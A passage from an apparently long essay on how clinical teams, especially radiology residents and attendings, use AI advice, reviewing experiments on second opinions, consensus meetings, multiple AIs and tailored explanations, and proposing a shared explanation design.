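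This is a serious problem for any department that wants to log how its juniors use AI. It applies even to feedback meant to help them, such as telling a junior how often she has switched to the AI's answer. If she expects her senior to see that number, she may lower it by rejecting good advice.

One reply is that the stigma will fade as AI becomes ordinary. Dolan reports that in the last of Reif and colleagues' experiments, frequent AI users were less likely to think other users lazy, and the penalty disappeared when the task clearly suited AI. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises similar research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, who found that people criticised the use of AI for practical tasks such as coding far less than its use for social ones. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that as AI use becomes standard, observers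 learn less from knowing who uses it.

These findings may be reassuring about a label that reads only "AI-assisted", but less so about a log of changed answers. All of Almog's workers used the same AI, on a task designed around it, and they still didn't want to be seen changing their minds. Even if a hospital gives every resident the same tool, some will follow it more often than others.

A better reply is that the specialist saw how often a worker switched but not how often switching was right. If a senior could see a junior's RAIR and RSR instead of a count of switches, they might find that someone who looked dependent had used the advice well. Nobody has tested whether this would remove the penalty, and it might not, since Almog's raters could see everyone's accuracy and still rated people lower for switching.

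A department could also let the second reviewer see the record of a case but keep it out of appraisals. This would be difficult where the attending who reviews a resident's reports also assesses the resident. A rule against using the record would help only if residents believed that attendings would follow it.

Leaving disclosure to the junior is probably the worst option. Juniors most worried about their reputation would say nothing, and the senior would take their reports for independent opinions. An automatic log prevents this, although juniors could still respond by following the AI less. In Almog's experiment, visibility lowered workers' accuracy by 2.7 points, while in Strasbourg, showing the source was associated with a gain of about five points. The tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other. Reputation was also not at stake in Strasbourg, because the label never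 revealed that a radiologist had used AI. In a real department, a label could have both effects.

### A minimal record

A useful record doesn't need to be long. Five entries would give the senior most of what she needs. In this invented example, a resident changes her mind about a head scan:

| Entry | Example | What the senior can learn |
|---|---|---|
| First opinion | No haemorrhage | What the resident thought without the AI |
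| AI advice | Haemorrhage, left frontal lobe | Whether they disagreed |
| Explanation seen | Opened the marked image | What may have persuaded her |
| Final opinion | Haemorrhage, left frontal lobe | Whether she followed the AI |
| Reason for change | "Overlooked it; visible on two slices" | What to check on the scan |

The software should save the first opinion before it shows the advice, because a resident who has seen the advice can't reliably reconstruct what she would have thought without it. The software can record the advice and the explanation automatically. It should also record which version of the AI gave the advice, since an update can change the AI's mistakes. Almog's experiment logged the first answer, the advice and the final answer. iRecord's log has the advice and the recorder's choice but no first opinion.

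The resident's first opinion largely shows whose judgement the report contains. If she wrote "haemorrhage" before seeing the flag, the senior has two opinions, hers and the AI's. If she wrote "no haemorrhage" and then changed her mind, the finding came from the AI, and only the reason she gives can show whether she recognised the haemorrhage or just deferred to the AI. That reason is the least trustworthy entry on the form, because she may have taken it from the AI's explanation. The form should therefore let her choose "I wasn't sure and followed the AI", and nobody should penalise her for choosing it.

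Asking people for a first opinion may lead them to ignore good advice afterwards, as the veterinary radiologists did. A department could ask for first opinions on a random sample of cases and leave that entry blank on the rest. When it is blank, the senior should treat agreement between the resident and the AI as a single opinion.

Ideally, the senior would record her own answer before opening the record. If she has no time, she can at least use it to decide which cases to check most carefully. A case where the resident changed a firm answer without giving a reason deserves more of her attention than one where the resident found the haemorrhage unaided.

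No experiment has tested a record like this one. A department could test it by adapting the Strasbourg design, giving seniors the full record for a random half of reports and a plain "AI-assisted" label for the other half. It would then count the errors the seniors caught and the right answers they overturned. It would also need a period without any record, to find out whether being recorded had led residents to reject good advice.

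## When the group decides together

A senior who sees from the record that a resident changed her answer to match the AI's may ask her why. The review then becomes a discussion, and the outcome of any disagreement with the AI depends on who makes the final decision.

If the senior listens to the resident and then decides alone, the resident has given a *second opinion*, and the senior can ignore her disagreement with the AI. In a *discussion among equals*, such as two residents who have to agree on a report, either of them can hold up the decision, so they have to deal with the disagreement. In a *consensus meeting*, someone may outrank the others, even if it looks like a discussion among equals. In the study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the two radiologists who had read a mammogram met with a programme director and could now see the AI's result. A disagreement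 with the AI might end in that meeting because the director takes a side.

The experiments only partly support the common expectation that all three arrangements will correct the AI's errors. People tend to expect this because a group should be harder to mislead than one person.

### A second opinion for one decider

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They all saw the answers of an AI that was right about 15 of the 20, and some also saw a second adviser's answers. Nobody answered before seeing the advice, so over-reliance here means the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, and under-reliance means the share of its right answers that they rejected.

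In the first experiment, 428 people took part and the second opinions came from other crowd workers, who had judged the reviews without the AI. These opinions reduced over-reliance but raised under-reliance, and accuracy didn't change significantly. When the advisers were workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. What this does to accuracy depends on a, the share of cases the AI gets right:

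change in accuracy = (1 − a) × 12 − a × 6.1

At a = 0.75, the result is a loss of about 1.6 points. The two effects cancel when the AI is right about 66% of the time. If people reacted the same way to any AI, a second opinion like this would help them when the AI is less accurate than that and harm them when it is more accurate.

Disagreement seems to have worked as a general warning. When the second adviser contradicted the AI, people followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser agreed with the AI, they followed it no more than people who had no second opinion.

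In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI and others that it came from a worker. The opinions were the same, and the label made no significant difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that received second opinions. The Strasbourg radiologists benefited from a label, but they also knew the AI's usual mistakes.

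The third experiment, with 336 people, let some participants click a button to request a second opinion. Overall, these participants still rejected more of the AI's good advice than people without the button. But just over a third of them clicked it, so Lu and colleagues looked at those people separately. The 31 whose advisers usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the button, and did not reject significantly more of its correct answers.

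This is the most hopeful result of the three experiments, but the evidence for it is also the weakest. Lu and colleagues matched the two groups on age, education and similar characteristics, but people who ask for another opinion may be warier of the AI to begin with. They also had little idea when to ask, requesting an opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. For the 44 people whose advisers usually disagreed with the AI, asking did raise under-reliance.

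The second advisers were also inaccurate. Their rates of agreement imply that those who usually sided with the AI were right about 72% of the time, and those who usually disagreed with it about 42%, which is worse than chance. Participants spent only five to eight seconds on reviews of nearly 300 words, so they can't have read much of them. The experiments therefore show what people do with two opinions when they have hardly looked at the case. The results may apply well to an overloaded reviewer, but not to a resident and an attending who study a scan together.

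Lu and colleagues mention security centres, where a manager receives an analyst's recommendation as a ready-made second opinion. But the advisers in their own study were anonymous strangers without rank, so nobody had to contradict a boss either.

### When several AIs agree

If the label on a second opinion doesn't matter, a department might want to use more AIs instead of more people. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people worked alone with one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time. For 50 cases, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered before and after seeing the AIs' advice. Three AIs made people more accurate than one did in two of the three tasks, and five brought no further gain.

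The table gives the results for people with three AIs. RAIR and RSR here refer to the answer that most of the AIs gave.

| Task | RAIR, all three AIs agree | RAIR, one dissents | RSR, all three AIs agree | RSR, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Second date | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, people whose first answer was right kept it between a fifth and two-fifths of the time. A single dissenting AI raised that share to at least 60%, but it also made people reject more good advice, much as the second opinions on film reviews did. When five AIs split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve accuracy in any task.

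Following a unanimous panel is often sensible because an answer that all the AIs give is more likely to be right. But these AIs were simple models that had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their three answers weren't independent. One participant said that when the AIs repeatedly disagreed with them, the majority seemed more correct. Others felt pressure to go along with the majority, although no other human was involved.

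### Teams of equals

An AI can also join the discussion. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) asked ten pairs of English teachers to rank three student essays with an AI that had an equal vote. The AI's scores came from a real model, while a hidden researcher controlled when it asked and answered questions. Everyone read the essays in silence for 15 minutes, presented a ranking, discussed the differences and voted.

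The teachers valued the AI's opinion, but it remained a secondary member of the group because it couldn't take in their arguments or follow the discussion. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show whether the AI improved the rankings, but it does show a risk in giving an AI an equal vote. If the AI misjudges an essay and one teacher agrees with it, the other teacher is outvoted two to one and can't change the AI's vote by arguing.

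A trivia tournament gives better figures on how teams use AI advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. Before each game, a team chose two AIs from a pool of 16. On one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then agreed on a final answer. They were right 42.8% of the time before the advice and 81.7% after it. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to trust would have scored 77.6%.

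Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and that AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Another version of the study, published in conference proceedings, covers the same matches and players but gives figures of 3.7% and 1.5%. The rate of missed chances may be somewhat higher than either version suggests, because both also report that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which would leave 5.6% missed.

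Teams did far worse when one AI shared their mistake. When the players and one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other AI was right, the players failed to switch 64.5% of the time (60.7% in the proceedings). A team can discuss a case at length and still treat an AI's agreement as proof.

Knowing more trivia didn't make a team better at using AI. The middling teams best balanced accepting and rejecting its advice, while one strong team rejected too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. Nine teams are too few to establish a pattern, but unaided skill was a poor predictor among the chest X-ray radiologists too.

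The players also judged explanations by the wrong features. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the players would choose its answer. A language model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time. The players' choices were easier to predict from whether the explanation contained quotations (70%) or resembled the question in meaning (66%). Only one feature, whether the explanation supported its answer with evidence from the question, was among the best predictors of both.

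In one round, one AI agreed with the players at 95% confidence, while the other disagreed at 80%. A player preferred the second AI's citation, which came from the question itself, and the team switched to its answer and was right. Following the more confident AI would have led the team to the wrong answer. Across the tournament, decisions that relied on confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. These are correlations, though, and a wrong explanation can also cite real evidence, as the goldfinch example showed.

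When two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75.0% by the end. But the teams could see after each question which AI had been right, whereas a hospital may wait two years to learn whether it missed a cancer.

Each team recorded only one answer before getting the AI's advice. If a player knew the answer but couldn't persuade her teammates, the study counted the whole team as wrong. No players answered the same questions alone, so the study can't show whether groups handle AI advice better than individuals.

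### Consensus meetings in breast screening

ScreenTrustCAD, the screening trial that used an AI as a third reader, has the most detailed figures on real meetings. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to mammograms that went to the consensus discussion, where the group decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

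| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The meetings recalled women about three times as often when only a radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. The two groups were almost the same size, yet the AI's flags led to 19 cancer diagnoses and the radiologists' to nine. The gap in cancers found is wider in the next two rows. The meetings recalled women more often when two radiologists had flagged them than when one radiologist and the AI had, but found nearly seven times as many cancers in the second group.

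This suggests that people in the meetings wanted stronger evidence before acting on an AI's flag, possibly because nobody in the room had argued for it. If the original readers attend, as they did in the third-reader study, a radiologist who flagged a mammogram can defend that decision. But when only the AI flagged it, both readers have already judged the mammogram normal, and agreeing with the AI would mean admitting they had missed something.

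The figures don't prove that the meetings dismissed the AI's flags too readily. The high share of cancers among the 86 recalled women may mean that the radiologists were good at telling which flags were real. To judge that, we need to know how many of the 1,800 women they didn't recall had cancer. If even 1% of them did, the meetings dismissed 18 cancers, almost as many as they found. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the investigators plan to check this by counting interval cancers once enough time has passed.

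Radiologists can dismiss a cancer at a consensus meeting. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* looked back at interval cancers in a Swiss programme from 2010 to 2019. Radiologists had noticed something and held a consensus conference in 26.1% of these cases, but had investigated further in only 13.5% of all the cases. About one in eight of the women therefore had no further tests after a meeting held without AI, although what the radiologists had discussed wasn't necessarily the later cancer.

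### A junior who is right

The hardest case for all these arrangements is when the AI is wrong, the senior agrees with it and the junior is right. Suppose the AI flags a haemorrhage on a head scan. The resident recognises it as a calcium deposit, but the attending thinks it is blood.

Discussion can correct this mistake only if the resident still believes her answer after learning that the AI and the attending disagree with her, says so, and convinces the attending. If she keeps her view 40% of the time, speaks up in 75% of those cases and persuades the attending in half of them, the chance of a correction is

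0.40 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.15

All three numbers are invented, but the first is near the top of the range for people who faced three AIs that agreed with one another. A resident may find one AI and one attending easier to resist than three AIs, or much harder if the attending writes the resident's appraisal.

The attending has already taken a side, so her position is closer to that of the trivia teams whose wrong answer an AI had confirmed. Those teams usually stuck to their answer. The second-opinion experiments suggest that the resident's disagreement would make her trust the AI less, but participants in those experiments heard both opinions before they answered.

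The group shouldn't necessarily side with the junior. If the AI is right in 85% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the resident in 80%, with independent errors, the AI is right and the resident wrong in 170 cases, and the reverse is true in 120. If the attending judges separately and is right 90% of the time, she sides with the AI in 153 of the 170 cases and 12 of the 120. The resident is then right in only 12 of the 165 cases (7%) where the AI and the attending both disagree with the resident.

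Now suppose the attending sees the AI's answer first, and it leads her to give up half of her right answers when the AI is wrong and correct half of her mistakes when it is right. She then sides with the AI in about 162 of the 170 cases where it is right and 66 of the 120 where it is wrong. This means that when she and the AI both disagree with the resident, the resident is right 29% of the time. The attending and the AI are still more likely to be right, but a group that outvotes the resident without looking at the scan again would get those 29% of cases wrong.

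Discussion helps most when the resident can point to decisive evidence. If a feature on the scan rules out blood, the attending can check it in seconds, and rank matters less. This kind of correction is easier in trivia, because people can often see that a right answer fits the clues once someone says it. If the question is about a faint shadow on a mammogram, the resident may have nothing conclusive to point to, and the group is more likely to defer to whoever is senior.

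### What to show in the meeting

The shared screen should first show the answer each person gave before anyone spoke and, where possible, before they saw the AI's advice. The teachers who ranked essays prepared their views in silence for this reason. In the head-scan example, the group would then always see the resident's answer, so the chance of a correction could rise from 15% to as much as 50%. It would probably rise less than that, because a resident who has since changed her mind may not defend her first answer well. Leaving the names off until the group has looked at the case would make it harder to defer to rank.

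If someone saw the AI's answer before giving her own, the screen should show this next to her answer, so that the group doesn't count her agreement with the AI as a separate opinion against a lone dissenter.

The screen should show each answer with its evidence beside it, such as a mark on the scan. This is more useful than a confidence score, particularly when two AIs disagree. If there are several AIs, the group should see whether they disagree and whether they were trained on the same data.

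It is harder to decide when to reveal that a flag came from the AI. Knowing the source helped individual readers in Strasbourg, but people in the ScreenTrustCAD meetings may have discounted flags because they came from the AI. A possible compromise is that everyone looks at the marked area and records whether they would recall the woman before learning where the flag came from. None of these studies tested that order.

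The group also needs to learn how its past decisions turned out. Showing it the 22% figure as the AI's record would be misleading, because that figure covers only the women whom the radiologists had picked out for recall. A fairer record would follow everyone the AI flagged, including the women the group sent home.

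## One explanation for everyone or a different one for each reader

In a meeting, everyone looks at the same screen. The rest of the time, the resident and the attending open a scan on separate computers, and the software could explain the same flag differently to each of them. The argument for doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People with different expertise need different things from an explanation.
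2. The system can tell how much expertise each person has.
3. People make better decisions when the explanation fits their expertise.
4. So each person should get their own explanation.

The three premises would be enough to support the conclusion for someone working alone. When two people share a decision, the conclusion also assumes that they lose nothing by seeing different explanations.

### What people want from an explanation

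Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 Merlin users, chosen to cover every combination of low, medium and high knowledge of birds and of AI. In a survey, participants claimed to be curious about almost everything, from the AI's training data to its reasoning about a particular photo. But when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, many admitted they wouldn't make much.

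Expertise in birds doesn't explain the exceptions. Three were people who use or build AI in their work, and one of them knew nothing about birds. Three more were unusually keen on birds and wanted to know how the AI handles hard cases, such as mockingbirds that imitate other species. None of these three were in the most experienced group of birders. If a hospital showed technical detail only to its most senior radiologists, some of them might not want it, and a resident who wanted it might not get it.

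Participants were more alike in their practical wishes, and all 20 wanted information that would help them use the app better. Eight asked to see the AI's confidence, and four wanted more detailed output, such as which seconds of a recording contained a particular species. Fourteen said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app.

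Some of these needs depend on a person's place in the workflow. Advice on taking a clearer photograph helps the junior biologist in the field but not the senior biologist who reviews the picture a month later. A resident may want to learn from an explanation, while the attending mainly wants to know whether to sign the report.

The interviews therefore only partly support the first premise. They suggest that people share many needs, and that the differences come from their knowledge of AI, their interest and their job at least as much as from their subject expertise. Kim and colleagues also used mock-ups of explanations to ask people what they wanted, and people may want things that don't improve their decisions.

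Some evidence suggests that expertise changes the effect of an explanation as well as the demand for it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave doctors eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. In four of the cases, arrows pointed to the area that had determined the diagnosis. As the title states, the physicians who benefited weren't experts in the task, and they benefited from correct advice. In the bird experiment, however, non-experts rejected more good advice when the pictures didn't fit it.

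### Whether the system can tell who is asking

A system could judge a reader's expertise by looking up her job title, asking her to rate herself, testing her, or guessing from her behaviour. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a prototype that estimates the user's expertise from her wording and typing each time she asks a question, then adapts its answer. In an accounting example, the answer explains the difference between separate and consolidated financial statements before it discusses goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets. For users with intermediate expertise, the prototype focuses on reasoning that they could apply to other problems.

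In a hospital, a system's guesses about a reader's expertise could easily be wrong. The system may class an attending as a beginner because she types only three words between cases, or a resident as a specialist because he copies a phrase from a textbook. It could also estimate an attending's knowledge of haemorrhages correctly but fail to detect that she has barely used the tool.

How much these mistakes matter depends on the harm they do. Suppose a fitted explanation raises someone's accuracy by g points, an ill-fitting one lowers it by h points, and the system chooses the right one with probability p. The average change is then

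p × g − (1 − p) × h

If a poorly matched explanation does as much harm as a well-matched one does good, tailoring helps whenever the system classifies readers correctly more than half the time. The system has to be right more than 75% of the time if a poor match does three times as much harm. If it classifies each of two readers correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, both get the right version in only 64% of cases. In the other 36%, at least one of them has an explanation meant for somebody else and probably doesn't know it.

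A senior colleague who accidentally opens an explanation written for a beginner might not recognise it as one. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports two studies in which a language model adapted explanations of task plans to AI experts, experts in the field and non-experts. Participants then tried to say which group each explanation was for. They were right 49.8% of the time in a study about construction and 62.4% in one about agriculture, where they recognised only 23.3% of the explanations written for non-experts. The adaptation may still have worked, because people reported understanding the adapted explanations better than the original ones.

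### Whether a good fit improves decisions

In radiology, the most direct support for tailoring explanations to the reader comes from an experiment summarised in *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (Calisto, 2023). Fifty-two clinicians compared a conventional AI agent for breast imaging with one that made its tone and explanations more assertive or more tentative depending on their experience. Clinicians diagnosed faster and more accurately with the adaptive agent, and novices benefited most. Clinicians also reported more trust in it. The summary is promotional and doesn't give the size of these gains.

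Tailoring explanations to readers' expertise is worthwhile only if the version that is best for one group is worse for the other. If, for example, novices score 70% with tentative wording and 78% with assertive wording, while experts score 85% and 88%, the department should use the assertive wording for everyone, even though novices gain more from it. A tailored agent may likewise beat a conventional one because its explanations are better for all readers. To test whether the tailoring was responsible, researchers have to give some novices the experts' version and some experts the novices' version.

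The bird experiment, which found no effect of tone, came closer to such a test because both groups saw every kind of wording, but the wordings differed by only a phrase or so. Calisto's agent adapted its explanations as well as its tone, so its advantage may have come from the explanations rather than the firmness of its tone.

Time pressure can also cancel the benefit. In the pilot study *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), participants answered two sets of timed exam questions with an AI assistant, which adapted its answers to their self-reported expertise for one set. Non-experts received fuller answers but didn't always benefit from them, even if they would have preferred such answers with more time. A resident on a night shift is also short of time, unlike someone using Merlin on a weekend walk.

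### If explanations don't help on average

Fitting explanations to different people is of little use if explanations make no difference. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

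These results did not differ significantly by whether the AI gave an explanation, whether it gave its confidence, or what type of people took part. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and confidence and more to how people and AIs divide the work.

An average like this can hide an explanation that helps some people and harms others. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in their main results to something other than sampling error, and acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect the effects of combinations of factors. Expertise and explanation could be one such combination, but advocates of tailoring need evidence for that, and the result for types of participant doesn't provide it.

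Relative skill did make a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the human-AI combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. An attending may therefore benefit more from an explanation than a resident, even though the resident has more errors to correct.

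The meta-analysis also compares experiments that differed in much more than their explanations. A cleaner test keeps the AI and the task the same and adds explanations for a random half of the participants. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone received the AI's score from 0 to 100, and half also received a heatmap highlighting the areas of the image that led to the score.

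| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on cases with a defect or lesion and their accuracy on cases without one. The AI's balanced accuracy was 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays, and both groups with heatmaps did slightly better. The heatmaps didn't significantly slow anyone down.

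These results don't contradict the meta-analysis, because Senoner and colleagues asked a different question. They compared people who had an explanation with people who had only a score, and nobody worked without the AI. But the experiments show that an explanation can help a lot under favourable conditions. The participants knew the work, the tasks resembled their jobs, and the heatmap showed them where to look.

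The factory workers also had a picture of a faultless product beside each image. If the heatmap highlighted a missing component, they could quickly confirm it by comparing the two. The radiologists had no such reference, and a highlighted shadow can look like a lesion when it isn't one. This may be why the heatmaps helped workers catch the AI's mistakes, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of them.

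The difference on wrong predictions may be due to chance, but if it is real, it matters more for some team members than for others. Suppose the AI is right about 850 of 1,000 scans. At the rates in the table, a radiologist with a heatmap follows 82 more right predictions than one without, and accepts ten more wrong ones. That is a very good trade-off for a first reviewer, but a less attractive one for a second reviewer whose job is to catch the errors the first accepted. The department might therefore show the first reviewer the heatmap at once, and show the second the same heatmap only after she has recorded an answer. The timing would depend on each reviewer's place in the workflow, regardless of expertise.

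### Two private conversations with the same AI

The hardest case for tailoring is when nobody planned it. A resident and an attending are unsure about a bright spot on a head scan, and each privately asks the same language model. The resident says she is in her first year and asks whether the spot could be a haemorrhage. The attending describes it in technical terms and asks about calcification. The resident gets a reply that a haemorrhage is likely and that she should call her senior. The attending gets several reasons to suspect calcium, so when the two meet, each thinks the AI's reply supports her view.

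The two answers give different advice, so the team has no single AI answer to accept or reject. A difference in vocabulary alone would have done little harm. A system like *ExPerT* is meant to give different people different answers, and a beginner may well need the longer one. The attending's question also mentioned calcium, which may be why it appeared in the model's answer.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, state that the factual part of an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets the business that deploys the model specify which of several users in a conversation has authority over what, so a hospital could give the attending the final say. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and actual behaviour may differ. A rule about authority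 in a shared conversation also doesn't help two people who consult the model separately.

Private conversations can mislead a team even when the answers match. Suppose that a model is right in 85% of yes-or-no cases whoever asks, and that it gives the two colleagues different answers in 10% of cases. It must then give both of them the right answer in 80% of cases and both the wrong one in 10%. When their answers match, the chance that they are right is

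0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) = 0.89

If two independent advisers were each right 85% of the time, they would be right 97% of the time when they agreed on a yes-or-no question. A resident's report that she "checked with the AI as well" adds much less than the attending may think, because the opinions are not independent.

When the AI gives two readers different answers, its advice favours neither side, but the disagreement shows that the model's answer depends on how someone asks. That is a good reason to look at the scan again. The readers will discover this only if they compare their questions and answers. The department could have them ask in one shared conversation, or attach both questions and both answers to the case.

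### Why more detail can mislead

Showing several AI outputs side by side carries its own risk. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The advice came from separate calls to one language model, GPT-5.1. One call used the photographs, another the specifications, such as mileage and age, and a third combined them into the overall advice. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the two partial assessments. Half of each group received written explanations as well.

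The overall advice was correct 75% of the time, whether or not the two partial assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but participants treated it as evidence. When the two assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made practically no difference.

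Written explanations improved accuracy, but mainly by making people more willing to follow good advice. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad. People given only the overall advice decided correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those given the partial assessments and explanations. Both groups would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI's advice.

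In a real tool, agreement between two assessments might be a sign that the advice is right, and ignoring that agreement would then be a mistake. The participants were also ordinary car buyers, and those who knew more about cars overruled more of the wrong advice. Even so, a radiologist who saw "image: haemorrhage" beside "patient history: haemorrhage" could easily mistake these for two opinions when both came from one model. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict and explaining the conflict. They haven't tested this, and just showing a conflict didn't help their participants.

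### A shared core with optional layers

Separate explanations can also leave team members unaware of what the others have seen. If the attending never sees what persuaded the resident, she can't tell whether it was good evidence, poor evidence or an explanation meant for someone else. She may assume the resident knows something that appeared only on her own screen.

One compromise is to give everyone the same core explanation and let each person open further layers of detail. The software can suggest different layers to residents and attendings, but it hides no layers from anyone. Each person can also see what the software showed the others.

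Some evidence supports showing the full explanation to everyone. In *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), people used an AI adviser to choose a laptop. Novices found the advice more helpful when it explained terms in the specifications. In the versions without explanations, these terms confused 60% of them. Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between versions, so the extra text didn't seem to bother them. The paper recommends a single interface for both groups. However, these are opinions about shopping advice, and an attending with 80 scans to read may have less patience for extra text.

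Juniors and seniors can also both do well with a shared explanation. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (2024), nine radiologists of varying seniority received the same example images and scores from an AI for breast ultrasound. Both juniors and seniors improved on several measures. But they also received the AI's estimate of the cancer risk, so it isn't clear how much the examples contributed.

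This is how the design might look for one head scan, with the evidence for each part:

| Part of the display | What it shows | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Core: advice | "Possible haemorrhage, left frontal lobe", with the area marked | Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays |
| Core: confidence | "70 of the last 100 flags like this were right" | Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of showing confidence |
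| Core: known failures | "Often mistakes calcium deposits for blood" | Readers in Strasbourg had a summary like this, but nobody tested its effect separately |
| Layer suggested to the resident | Similar scans, and how to tell blood from calcium | Proposal |
| Layer suggested to the attending | The patient's earlier scans | Proposal |
| View of the other person's screen | Which layers the resident opened before her final answer | Proposal |

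Suppose the resident first writes "no haemorrhage" and then sees the flag. She opens the similar scans, and all three show confirmed haemorrhages that look like the spot she is assessing. She changes her answer and gives "typical appearance" as her reason. She doesn't open the comparison of blood and calcium, where she would have read that calcium is usually denser on a CT scan and tends to look the same on older scans.

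The attending looks at the images without the AI and writes "unsure". She then opens the core, notices the warning about calcium and checks the patient's earlier scans. The same spot was there two years ago, so it is almost certainly calcium. Finally, she opens the view of the resident's screen and sees that it showed three haemorrhages and no comparison with calcium. She now knows why the resident changed her mind and can tell the resident to check older scans before trusting a resemblance.

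With fully tailored explanations, the attending would probably have reached the same diagnosis but learned less about the resident. If her explanation had pointed her to the earlier scan, she could have assumed that the resident had seen it too and misread it, and corrected a mistake the resident hadn't made.

The attending might equally have been wrong. If the older scan showed a different spot nearby, she could have dismissed a new haemorrhage. Seeing the resident's screen would still have helped, because it would have shown that the resident hadn't seen the older scan and had no particular reason to reject it. The two doctors would still have had to compare the scans.

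The attending should open the view of the resident's screen last, as she did here. If she saw the three haemorrhages first, they might persuade her too, just as matching photographs misled experts in the bird experiment.

People may not open the optional layers they need. The resident in the example skipped the most useful page, perhaps because three matching pictures had already convinced her. The software could open the comparison with calcium automatically whenever a reader changes their answer to match a flag of a type that is often wrong. This would take the resident a little extra time, but only on those cases. The system wouldn't need to guess how expert she is, because it would respond to something she had just done.

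The view of the other person's screen also has to be short, or nobody will read it. It could list only the differences, such as "The resident saw three similar scans that you haven't opened. She didn't see the scan from two years ago." Since residents may object to having their clicks shown, a department could include what was on the screen but not how long the resident looked at it or how often she went back.

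No experiment has tested the whole design. A department could compare it with identical explanations for everyone and with fully separate ones by randomly assigning pairs of residents and attendings to each version. The scans would have to include enough AI errors to measure how many each pair missed. After each case, the researchers could ask the attending to explain how the resident had reached an answer, then check that explanation against what the resident had seen. If attendings with separate explanations were wrong much more often, the department would have found a drawback of tailoring that studies of one person can't measure.

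## Who answers for the shared decision

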